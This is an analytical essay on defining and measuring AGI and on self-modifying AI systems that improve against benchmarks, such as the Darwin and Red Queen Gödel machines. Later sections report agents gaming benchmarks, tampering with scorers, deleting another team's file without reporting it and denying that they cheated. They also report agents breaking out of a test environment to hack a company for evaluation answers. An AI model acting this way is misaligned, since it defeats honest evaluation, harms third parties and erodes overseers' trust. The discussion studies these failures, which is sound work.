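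For testing, this means the reward no longer measures success. A tax AI with access to its own score file could give itself 100% while getting every return wrong. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) explores the possibility that a system might also rewrite its goals. If a tax AI came to value speed over accuracy, it might do well by its new standard while its returns got worse, so testers should keep scoring it by the original standard.

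Ring and Orseau also considered an environment that can overwrite the agent's code. In their simplified case, the only alternative to the agent's original program is a useless one. The best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because it can already give itself the maximum reward and would lose it only if its program were replaced.

*Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) considers the possibility that the environment might also alter the agent's memory. The "whole history" on which π depends is then whatever record is left. The harness that discarded Astra's reasoning after every move in ARC-AGI-3 was a mild example, and it lowered Astra's score considerably.

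*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* goes furthest. The agent proposes its next program, but the environment decides what that program will be. In the final version the environment also does the agent's computing, so there is no separate agent. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. The agent starts as a square patch of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and it succeeds for as long as the heart survives. Other patterns, called gliders, can drift in and destroy the heart. After a few steps the patch may have moved or merged with its surroundings, and it is hard to say where the agent ends.

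They can still assign a value, which they calculate one step at a time:

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)], summed over every possible πₜ

Here ρ is the probability that the world produces the next state πₜ given the history so far, u is how good the resulting history is, and γₜ is the weight given to that moment. A starting program is valuable if it is likely to lead to good histories. Only the starting program has a fixed maximum length, because the world determines what comes later.

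However, the score now depends on ρ, a description of the whole universe, and Orseau and Ring admit that we "greatly lack insight" into it. They also point out that no reward-seeking agent can be the best everywhere once the environment contains its code. For any such agent, there is a possible environment that detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent 1.

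Theorists are still trying to repair the old picture, in which a boundary separates the system from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tried having an AIXI-like agent predict its own actions by the same rules it uses for everything else, and found that it can fail to learn some sequences if an adversary chooses them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) offers a different construction meant to solve the problem. Test designers can restore the boundary more easily, by keeping the answers and the scoring program on a machine that the system can't write to.

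### Present ability and potential

Most arguments about B concern whether to judge a system by what it can do now or by what it could become, rather than exotic cases like a delusion box.

Psychologists have had the same argument about children. The psychologist H. Woodrow defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", which would make a quick-learning child highly intelligent, even though a child can't do most of what an adult can. Legg and Hutter think the disagreement is about whether someone has to solve a problem immediately, after a little learning, or just eventually. Solving it immediately may only show experience, but eventual success may not show much either, because a program that tries every possible answer will succeed in the end if it can recognize the right one.

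Potential ability is almost meaningless without a budget of time and computing power. Given unlimited time, even a very stupid search program could do a vast range of things. It is much more useful to know that B could score 80% given four days and its usual computing power. Testers can check this by waiting four days, whereas B's ten-year potential is much harder to check.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by present ability, since it refers to systems that outperform people, not systems that could learn to. That seems right for deciding whether AI can replace an accountant this year. But a system's potential over the next few months may matter more for deciding how closely to watch it. A single label can't serve both purposes if a system has the potential but not the present ability.

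### Definitions built on adaptation

Other definitions make learning the standard. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett has proposed that AGI should mean an "artificial scientist". The most detailed recent proposal is superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), from four researchers including AI pioneer Yann LeCun.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that people aren't general. They say we are good at what evolution selected for and can't see what we are missing. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who may be the greatest human chess player ever but is only good at chess for a human, since computers beat him easily. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that the brain is extremely general because it could in principle learn anything computable,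 given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention. Both sides can be right, because they are assuming different limits on resources such as time and memory.

A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. The measure is how quickly the system learns. This measure suits a self-redesigning system much better than a list of skills does. It covers B's 5 points a day, whether B improves by practicing or by rewriting its code.

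Someone still has to choose the tasks, though, because B might gain 5 points a day at tax returns and nothing at writing comedy. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the tasks outside the human domain to those with "utility", but they leave that word undefined and call the choice largely orthogonal to their argument, even though it affects whether a particular system qualifies. They also reject OpenAI's definition as impossible to assess because its list of tasks keeps growing, but the list covered by "any task humans can do" keeps growing too.

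A test of learning speed also has to limit the resources a system can use, since the system that learns in the fewest days may not be the one that uses the fewest resources. To test an artificial scientist, someone has to decide which science it should work on and whether it gets a laboratory.

Recursive self-improvement complicates this further because, as Yampolskiy puts it, the system "gets better at getting better". If B gains 5 points a day this week and 10 points a day next week, a measurement of its learning speed goes out of date almost as quickly as its score did. You could measure how fast the speed is rising, but that rate might change too. A definition based on adaptation is still an improvement for a system that learns at a steady rate, since nobody has to rewrite it each time the system picks up a skill.

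### Can anything certify AGI?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that claims about AGI are undefined unless they specify a set of tasks, a probability for each task, a way of scoring performance and a resource budget. Majumdar lists nine conditions for AGI. The simplest, breadth, requires the system to reach a given standard with at least a given probability on a randomly drawn task.

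The same system can be AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. Suppose an AI gets every household's tax return right and every company's wrong, and the breadth condition allows it to fail 10% of the time. It passes at a firm where 5% of the clients are companies and fails at a firm where 15% are.

This is correct, but it applies to more than AGI. Whether someone is a good driver depends on the roads, and we still find driving tests useful. Legg and Hutter's formula also involves such a choice, because its weights depend on the programming language used to measure K. A language that makes an environment's description 20 bits longer divides that environment's weight by about a million. Legg and Hutter expect the differences to be small for reasonable languages, but that depends partly on which languages count as reasonable.

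Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being AGI, but the proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. In the tax example, that means more than 10 percentage points. A tiny change is enough only if the system was already close to the allowed failure rate.

Majumdar's result on certification bears most on self-redesign. It uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given behavioral property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. For example, a tax program might run another program, X, in the background and start producing nonsense if X ever finishes. Certifying the tax program requires knowing whether X will finish, and Alan Turing showed that no general method can determine that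 for every X.

Majumdar concludes that no computable procedure, including one inside the AI itself, can certify AGI without error. A plan for recursive self-improvement in which each version verifies that its successor is an AGI would therefore be "ill-posed".

This isn't alarming, because self-improvement doesn't require a perfect certifier. Rice's theorem rules out a method that is right about *every* program, but someone may still be able to find out about a particular one. For example, a program that only prints 0 is clearly not AGI. It is also doubtful that the theorem applies here, since Majumdar's agents have limited time. If every task ends after 30 minutes and the list of tasks is finite, you could in principle run the system on all of them and count its successes, and X could not run forever.

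In practice, people would test a sample. Suppose a system fails at least 10% of tasks. The chance that it passes 50 randomly chosen tasks in a row is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Fifty straight passes are therefore strong evidence, though not proof, that a system fails less than 10% of the time. They won't distinguish a system that fails 9.9% of the time from one that fails 10.1%.

One of Majumdar's other theorems even supports this use of statistics. It limits the average gap between a system's score on a sample of tasks and its true score on the whole distribution to

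√(2*I* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of tasks in the sample and *I* measures how much information about those particular tasks has found its way into the system. If the system has learned nothing from them, *I* is zero and the sample is right on average. If *I* is 2 and there are 400 tasks, the average gap could be as large as 10 percentage points. This is a precise version of the familiar complaint about training on the test.

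For a system like B, the formula raises a more practical worry than undecidability. Fifty passes on Monday are evidence about Monday's version, so Tuesday's version needs its own test. If the testers reuse the same fifty tasks every day, and B keeps whichever changes raise its score, its code gradually accumulates information about those tasks. *I* rises, and the score becomes less trustworthy as it improves. Fresh tasks would avoid this, but the testers would need a continuing supply of them.

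A self-redesigning system could look for proofs instead of running tests. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents that approve a change to themselves only after proving it acceptable. It warns that the rules of proof are hard to get right. Rules that are too powerful become inconsistent and may let the agent approve obviously bad changes, while rules that are too weak prevent it from approving obviously good ones. In practice, experiments with self-editing programs rely mostly on tests.

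### Better at what?

Even with perfect tests, it may be unclear whether a new version of a system is an improvement. Yampolskiy points out that this is easy to judge for a program with one job, such as sorting a list, because we can check whether it got faster. General-purpose software may get better in one domain and worse in another.

Suppose B scores 80 on tax and 60 on law, and a redesign changes the scores to 90 and 45. If the two subjects count equally, the average falls from 70 to 67.5 and B should reject the change. If three quarters of its work is tax, the weighted average rises from 75 to 78.75 and B should accept it. B can run the tests itself, but it can't work out the weights from the results. Somebody has to choose them, and over many redesigns that choice will shape what sort of system B becomes. B could avoid the choice by accepting only changes that do no harm anywhere, but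 it would then reject many good ones, and it would have to test itself on everything to be sure.

Yampolskiy suggests approximating intelligence with machine IQ tests that correlate strongly with the *g* factor, the general ability that psychologists infer from people's scores. This works fairly well for people, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. There is less reason to expect that pattern in a machine that is superb at mathematics and mediocre at freelance work, and even less after the machine has redesigned itself to do well on the IQ test.

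Yampolskiy asks what "self" means once most of a system's code has been replaced. He considers dropping the word and treating the system as trying to build a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. On that view, if a company announces in March that its system is AGI, and the system has replaced all its code by June, the announcement is about a program that nobody runs any more. The company would need to say which version it tested, and then test the new one.

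## How working self-modifying systems depend on benchmarks

Programs that rewrite their own code already exist, though they are far more modest than Good's ultraintelligent machine. Most are coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing files and running commands. The best-documented ones rewrite only their harness, not the model's weights. Each needs an evaluator, a way to judge whether a new version is better than the old one, and in practice this has usually been a benchmark.

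### From proof to trial and error

The theoretical ideal of a self-modifying system needs no benchmark. *Goedel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that starts with a utility function, a rule for how good any outcome is. While the program works, part of it searches for a mathematical proof that some rewrite of its own code would raise its expected utility, even after allowing for the time spent searching. It makes the change only when it finds such a proof.

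A Gödel machine can rewrite its utility function, but only after proving that the change would be useful under the current one. This stops it from adopting a bogus function that offers huge rewards. The proof requirement also rules out any change whose benefit the machine can't prove, even if the change would be useful.

Requiring proof that a change helps would probably rule out almost every change to a program built on a language model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a new tool for running tests. Even a tool that seems obviously useful to a coding agent has effects that depend on how the model was trained, and a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Nobody knows how to prove a theorem about those effects, so the researchers dropped the proof requirement and let the program try changes and measure the results.

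Using benchmark tests instead of proofs makes self-modification practical, but it also makes the system depend much more on the quality of the test. A score is direct evidence only about the tasks in the benchmark, unlike a proof, which holds wherever its assumptions do.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a growing collection of coding agents and repeats the same steps:

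1. *Archive.* The search starts with a single agent, which has a model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Later agents join the archive even if they score worse than their parents.
2. *Choice of parent.* The system picks an agent at random. A high score raises an agent's chance of being picked and each working child lowers it, but the chance never falls to zero.
3. *Self-edit.* The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature, and writes that feature into its own code to make a child.
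4. *Test.* The child tries ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents go on to 200.
5. *Selection.* The system discards children that don't run or have lost the ability to edit code, and adds the rest to the archive.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which tests agents on changes to real Python projects. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some of the new features were simple, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it. Others changed how the agent worked, for example by having it attempt a task several times and using a model to choose the best attempt.

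Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the original agent did all the editing, so improved agents never edited others, and gains soon tapered off. The other kept no archive and always built on the latest working version, so a bad edit made later progress harder. The full system beat both, which suggests that self-editing and the archive each helped.

The gains transferred to another benchmark and a newer model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. With the newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved harness scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the original harness.

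The system couldn't retrain its model, change the rules for choosing parents or alter the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues relied on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is better at improving itself.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent's benchmark score turned out to be a weak predictor of how well its descendants would do. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' scores with how well their best descendants did. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was only 0.29 on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Some high scorers had disappointing descendants, and some of the best descendants came from mediocre agents.

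The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore chooses parents by pooling each agent's test results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent X passes 30 of 50 tests and its two children pass 25 and 20, while agent Y passes 25 and its children pass 30 and 35. The Darwin machine would favor X because its own score is higher. The Huxley machine would favor Y, because Y and its children passed 60% of their 150 tests, compared with 50% for X and its children. Pooled scores had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with later success on the two benchmarks. The advantage on SWE-bench is smaller, 0.51 against 0.41, if every agent counts equally instead of in proportion to how often it was tested.

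The best Huxley agent solved 34 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the best Darwin agent solved 32, both up from 24. The lead was small, but the Huxley search used less than half as much processor time. A longer Huxley run on all 500 tasks raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%, higher than that of any human-designed agent using the same model.

Pooling gives a practical measure of potential rather than present ability, but "potential" here just means future scores on the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues prove that perfect knowledge of how an agent's descendants will do would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's choices. The proof assumes that only the final agent's performance on the evaluation tasks matters.

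### Editing the editor

The Darwin machine also used a hand-written procedure, which no agent could change, to turn the test logs into instructions for the next edit. This worked for coding because a better coder is usually better at rewriting code, but an agent doesn't get better at rewriting itself by getting better at writing poetry.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the part that does the task and the part that edits into a single program, which can rewrite both. One task was to predict whether conferences had accepted AI papers. The hyperagents' median accuracy rose from 0% to 71%, though the starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format. The original Darwin machine stayed at 0%. A version of it that researchers had adapted to the task by hand reached 59%, which was not significantly different from the hyperagents' result.

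*Hyperagents* also tested editors that had developed on paper reviewing and robotics on a new task, building a program to grade Olympiad mathematics. Within 50 rounds these editors produced much better graders, while the median improvement from the original editor was zero. This looks like a small, real case of a system improving its ability to improve. However, the models, tasks and evaluation methods all stayed fixed, and the paper says the results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

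### Letting the evaluator change

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the evaluator change as well. "Red Queen" refers to the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do.

One reason to want this is that many tasks have no automatic test. No program can reliably say whether a scientific paper is good, but there are records of which papers human reviewers accepted. The Red Queen machine uses those records to evolve AI reviewers, and uses the reviewers to evolve AI writers. The danger is that a writer's acceptance rate can rise because the papers improved or because the reviewer became more lenient. The system has four rules to prevent this:

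- *Evaluators stay frozen within a period.* One reviewer judges every writer until the next checkpoint, so scores from the same period are comparable.
- *Replacement happens only at checkpoints.* Each checkpoint comes after about twice as many evaluations as the last.
- *Challengers compete on fixed ground truth.* For reviewers, this is a set of 100 real papers, half of which human reviewers accepted. A challenger must beat the current reviewer at matching those decisions, and a tie isn't enough.
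- *Replacement erases old scores.* The system deletes every score that depended on the displaced reviewer, and rescores old agents only when the search returns to them.

The comparison uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, so a short lucky streak isn't enough for a reviewer to be selected. The estimate is the 5th percentile of a probability distribution based on the reviewer's results so far. A reviewer that got all 5 of its papers right scores about 0.61, while one that got 90 of 100 right scores about 0.84.

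Erasing old scores means redoing many of them, but it appears necessary. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking of agents. Doubling the gap between checkpoints limits the repeated work to at most about 25,000 scores in a run of 12,288 evaluations. Replacing the evaluator after every evaluation could mean redoing 75 million.

### What the Red Queen machine achieved

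A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from the best Red Queen writer and 21.8% of those from a baseline whose evaluator never changed. The best writer came from a much longer search, but another Red Queen writer reached 38.8% with about the same resources as the baseline. One of the four reviewers was the system's own, but its favoritism doesn't explain the gain, because the rates without it are 43.7% for the best writer and 25.7% for the baseline. No human read the papers, so the result shows that the writers got better at satisfying AI reviewers, including some they hadn't evolved with. That is weaker evidence of good science than acceptance by human reviewers would be.

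AI reviewers are also known to favor AI-written papers. The baseline's reviewer accepted them at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. Iacob and colleagues tried to correct this by rewarding later reviewers for rejecting the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of papers from either source, but it matched human decisions 80% of the time, compared with 88% for the baseline's reviewer. Equal acceptance rates are a sensible goal only if the two sets of papers are about equally good, and nobody has established that.

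Coding already has automatic tests, so the evolved reviewer's judgments supplemented them. On Polyglot, the Red Queen coder passed 71.7% of 166 unseen tasks and the baseline passed 69.9%, a difference of 3 tasks, at a lower search cost. On DeepSWE, a newer and harder benchmark, the Red Queen coder passed 82.1% of 28 unseen tasks and the baseline passed 75.0%, a difference of only 2 tasks. Both coders used GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting, which scored 68.8% with a standard harness.

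It is also unclear how much the evolving reviewer contributed to that lead. Every reviewer before the last one accepted at least 80% of the code changes that failed the tests, so its judgments were almost worthless. The search produced its winning coder after three reviewer replacements, before the last reviewer, the only useful one, took over. Even that reviewer was crude, rejecting most of the correct changes along with most of the faulty ones.

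For proofs, the competitors included IMO25, a hand-designed proof-writing system that reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Three AI graders scored proofs of 20 problems on a scale from 0 to 7.

| Proof writer | Mean score | Scored at least 6 | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO25, built by hand | 4.07 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Baseline with fixed evaluator | 3.73 | 51.7% | 45.0% |
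| Best Red Queen prover | 4.33 | 61.7% | 48.3% |

IMO25, the hand-built system, still produced the largest number of complete proofs. The Red Queen prover's higher average came from nearly complete proofs, and it depends on which grader is used. The grader that evolved alongside this prover gave full marks to 60% of its proofs, while the other two gave full marks to 40% and 45%. All three gave full marks to 55% of IMO25's proofs. Without the evolved grader, the averages are nearly equal, at 4.03 for the Red Queen prover and 4.08 for IMO25. The evolved grader might still be right, since it agreed with human graders more than the other two did on a separate set of proofs. Only human graders could settle the question, and Iacob and colleagues used none for the new proofs.

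They list this among their limitations. They also say that the ground truth limits what the evaluators can become. Evaluators can drift if the ground truth is noisy or biased, and even good ground truth, which keeps them accurate, confines them to the distinctions it already makes.

### The benchmark as a ceiling

A self-improving agent can learn more than its test requires. The Darwin machine's agents, for example, got better at a benchmark they had never seen. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they argue, in a blog post about the Red Queen machine, that the test sets a ceiling on how good such an agent can become.

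The test limits what the search can select for. Suppose two versions of a tax AI both get every test return right, but one would do much better with farm income, which the test leaves out. Both get the same score, so the search is no more likely to select the better one, and from then on the AI gets better at farm income only by luck.

One of the Red Queen experiments reached this ceiling. A reviewer that never changed ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's test papers. The search had no other measure of quality, so it could not detect any further improvement. The reviewer matched human decisions only 78% of the time, so the perfect score probably reflected its errors as much as the quality of the papers.

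Replacing the evaluator lets the system improve further, but not indefinitely. If the ground truth is 100 equally weighted papers, and the system measures accuracy on them exactly, each new evaluator has to get at least one more paper right than the one before it, so there can be at most 100 replacements. After that, someone outside the loop has to revise the ground truth.

Self-modifying systems also make benchmark scores unreliable faster than human developers do, even without cheating. Suppose a search makes 80 versions of an agent, each with a 50% chance of passing each of 60 tasks. A typical version passes 30, but the luckiest will pass about 39. Keeping the highest scorer would appear to improve the agent from 50% to 65%, although all the versions are equally good. Human developers make the same mistake when they try many ideas and keep the best score, but they usually try fewer. The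 Huxley machine's long run made 8,000 evaluations on 500 tasks.

The usual remedy is to hide some tasks until the search is over, as Iacob and colleagues did. Those tasks remain a reliable test only until someone uses the results to decide what to build next. So the more a system redesigns itself, the more new tasks its testers need, and the more important it is that the system can't change the standard it is judged by.

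ARC Prize replaces the puzzles in its AGI benchmark when models saturate them, much as the Red Queen machine replaces its reviewers. But the Red Queen machine uses a new reviewer only if that reviewer agrees better with fixed human judgments, and nobody has a comparable set of correct answers about which systems are AGI.

### Raising the score without the ability

A search that selects versions by their scores will also select versions that cheat, if cheating raises the score. In a side experiment on getting models to make fewer things up, some versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine raised the score without fixing the problem.

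Ordinary AI agents cheat too. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

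GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Some of the strongest models rarely cheat, so capability doesn't make cheating inevitable. The scenarios measure how often agents cheat, not how much cheating inflates any particular benchmark score.

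*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much cheating inflated scores by checking individual attempts by 22 models at a cybersecurity benchmark. On average, the models passed 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. More than a third of the passes were therefore no evidence of the ability the benchmark was supposed to measure. Telling the models not to cheat reduced the cheating but didn't end it. Asking a model afterward whether it cheated may not help much either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated and most wouldn't admit it.

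A low cheating rate is less reassuring in a self-modifying system, because selection can make a rare fault common. Suppose a search produces 1,000 versions of an agent, and 0.8% of them, or eight, get a perfect score by cheating. The best version that doesn't cheat scores 60%. The eight rank highest, so a search that picks parents mainly by score will use them to produce new versions. The Darwin machine's archive would keep some lines that don't cheat, but it would still report a cheating agent as its best.

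Isolating the scoring program from the system doesn't help if the system can break into it. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a security evaluation.

### Could a stronger system set its own standard?

All these systems used models that may be poor judges of their own work. A much more capable model might notice that its test was too easy and write a better one, as a good mathematician can tell that a proof is sound without waiting for a referee. If so, the dependence on benchmarks is a limitation of current systems, and we can infer little from it about self-improvement in general.

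There is some evidence for this. The Red Queen machine's mathematics grader started with a one-line instruction and wrote its own detailed marking scheme, which brought its grades closer to those of human experts. Schmidhuber expects AI to overcome the remaining barriers to self-improvement. Jeff Clune, who worked on the Darwin machine and *Hyperagents*, thinks solutions to all of them exist and only need refining. He puts the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five, according to Schlak's *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (2026). Clune has also co-founded a company that has raised over $650 million to build such AI.

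Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, disagrees about the current state of the field. He told Schlak that the main gap is verification, because an AI that can't tell whether its new code is good may get stuck after one round of self-improvement. People also still choose which part of the code the AI should improve.

The Red Queen results fit Yang's view better, because the system used the grader's marking scheme only after checking it against human grades. But they don't refute the objection, because Iacob and colleagues never ran a version without ground truth and so can't show that it would have failed. The impossibility of perfect self-certification doesn't refute the objection either, since a self-improving system only needs a standard that is right often enough.

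The objection is most plausible where results are easy to check and the check is hard to cheat. Programs that learned chess and Go by playing against themselves became superhuman, with opponents that improved as they did. This worked because the rules always determined who had won. Code with good tests is somewhat similar, but scientific papers and most freelance work usually have to be judged by another person.

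Even a Gödel machine judges every change to itself, including a change to its utility function, by its current utility function, and a person wrote the first one. A system that developed its own standard might improve enormously by that standard, but anyone who wanted to know whether it could do an accountant's job would still have to check the tax returns it prepared.

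## Self-improvement as the next milestone

On September 6, 2026, three days after Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, OpenAI published figures on how much its AI agents contribute to its research. The post mentioned "RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, without spelling it out. Willison (2026), who blogs about programming with AI, guessed that RSI was "their new AGI".

Others had already compared RSI to AGI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* prompted much discussion in June, and the education company DeepLearning.AI titled its account of the reaction *RSI Is the New AGI*. The Japanese company Sakana AI launched an RSI Lab, and Fortune (2026) reported that many AI companies were pursuing RSI.

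"Superintelligence" has also become a popular goal. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* defines it as AI that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains, and reports that Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg expect it within years. This definition specifies which humans to compare the AI with more clearly than most definitions of AGI do. But whether an AI meets it depends on how you divide up the domains. Suppose an AI beats the best humans at mathematics and programming but not at law, teaching or comedy. It is superhuman in two domains out of five, or 40%. If you split mathematics into five branches, and the AI beats the best humans in each, it is superhuman in six out of nine, or 67%, even though its abilities haven't changed.

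Recursive self-improvement (RSI) looks like a more promising milestone than AGI, because people can observe a process more easily than they can measure a general quality like intelligence. But they don't agree on which process the term refers to.

### What counts as self-improvement

According to METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, everyone who uses the term means some kind of feedback from what AI can do to how AI improves. Some people, including Elon Musk, count any feedback. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also counts any feedback, including cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out.

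Anthropic reserves the term for an AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. On a strict reading, this means that no person chooses the goals, the methods or the standard for judging the results.

Whether today's laboratories have achieved RSI depends on which of these meanings is used. By the inclusive meaning, RSI is at least ten years old, because researchers were using AI to find better ways of training neural networks in 2016. By the strict meaning, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has achieved it, since people at both companies still decide what to work on and which results to pursue. In June 2026, OpenAI reported "early signs" of RSI in its systems, while Anthropic wrote, "We are not there yet." Both statements could be true of the same laboratory if they use different meanings of RSI.

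*What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, a forum post, makes a different distinction, between "easy" and "hard" recursive self-improvement (RSI). In easy RSI, AIs replace human researchers and build other, better AIs. In hard RSI, a system changes its own architecture but keeps its memories and goals. The laboratories' published figures all concern progress toward easy RSI. One commenter thought RSI was more of a continuum, and asked how far humans need to be removed from the process.

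*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly proposes that anyone who claims autonomous recursive self-improvement should specify how much people are involved and where. A single percentage for "automation" would hide the big difference between an AI that writes all the code while a person picks every experiment and one that picks the experiments while a person checks the code.

### What the laboratories measure

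Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged into its codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similarly fast change. Until June, agents at OpenAI ran fewer total hours than its researchers worked, but by mid-August they ran about three times as many.

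| Measure | Figure | Why it isn't a rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | over 80% | counts lines, whatever they are worth |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | more code may not mean more research |
| Output that Anthropic research staff thought they gained from Mythos Preview | 4 times | people estimated their own productivity |
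| Speedup that Mythos Preview achieved on a small training program | 52 times | depends on how inefficient the program was |
| OpenAI agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 | counts running time, including wasted time |

The companies admit most of this. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its metrics. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to OpenAI's total as one that spends eight hours fixing a serious bug.

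OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Without a threshold for "less", people could easily disagree in 2028 about whether OpenAI had met the goal. Agents still need a lot of steering. Researchers had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

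Even a perfect measure of coding speed would overstate the speed of research, because making one part of a job faster leaves the other parts as slow as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work in a research project 8 times faster and doesn't affect the rest. If the project used to take 100 days, it now takes

80/8 + 20 = 30 days

The whole project is therefore about 3.3 times faster. Even if the AI did its share instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the project could never be more than 5 times faster. These numbers resemble Anthropic's, but writing 80% of the code is not the same as doing 80% of the research.

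The human share can also grow. If people need 40 days instead of 20 because they have much more code to check, the project takes 50 days and is only twice as fast. Anthropic has found that human code review is a bottleneck. It now has Claude review every proposed change too, and estimates that these reviews would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Experiments are also slow, and faster coding doesn't provide more chips to run them on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

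A one-off speedup in AI research doesn't create a runaway loop, because progress keeps accelerating only if each generation of models helps more than the last. If a new generation used to take 12 months to develop and now takes 3.6, the next one will also take about 3.6 months unless the new models are better at research than the old ones.

### When the loop speeds up or fades

Cunningham and colleagues worked out how much more AI has to help with AI research to reach "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed. They avoid using "RSI" (recursive self-improvement) as a technical term.

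Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when someone finds a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Progress accelerates if

a + b × c > 1

- a is how strongly the pace of new discoveries responds directly to the efficiency already achieved. It is low if people have used up the easy ideas.
- b is how strongly the pace of discovery responds to AI capability.
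- c is how strongly AI capability responds to efficiency.

Each of these is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If b is 0.5, a 1% rise in AI capability makes discoveries come 0.5% faster. The sum plays the same role as the exponent r in the standard model of intelligence explosions, but writing it as a sum separates the effects researchers would have to measure.

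Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.2 and c is 2. The sum is 0.8, so AI keeps improving but its growth rate falls. If b rises to 0.4, the sum is 1.2 and growth gets faster as AI improves. Even if AI did all the research, progress could still slow down if good ideas became scarcer faster than AI got better at finding them.

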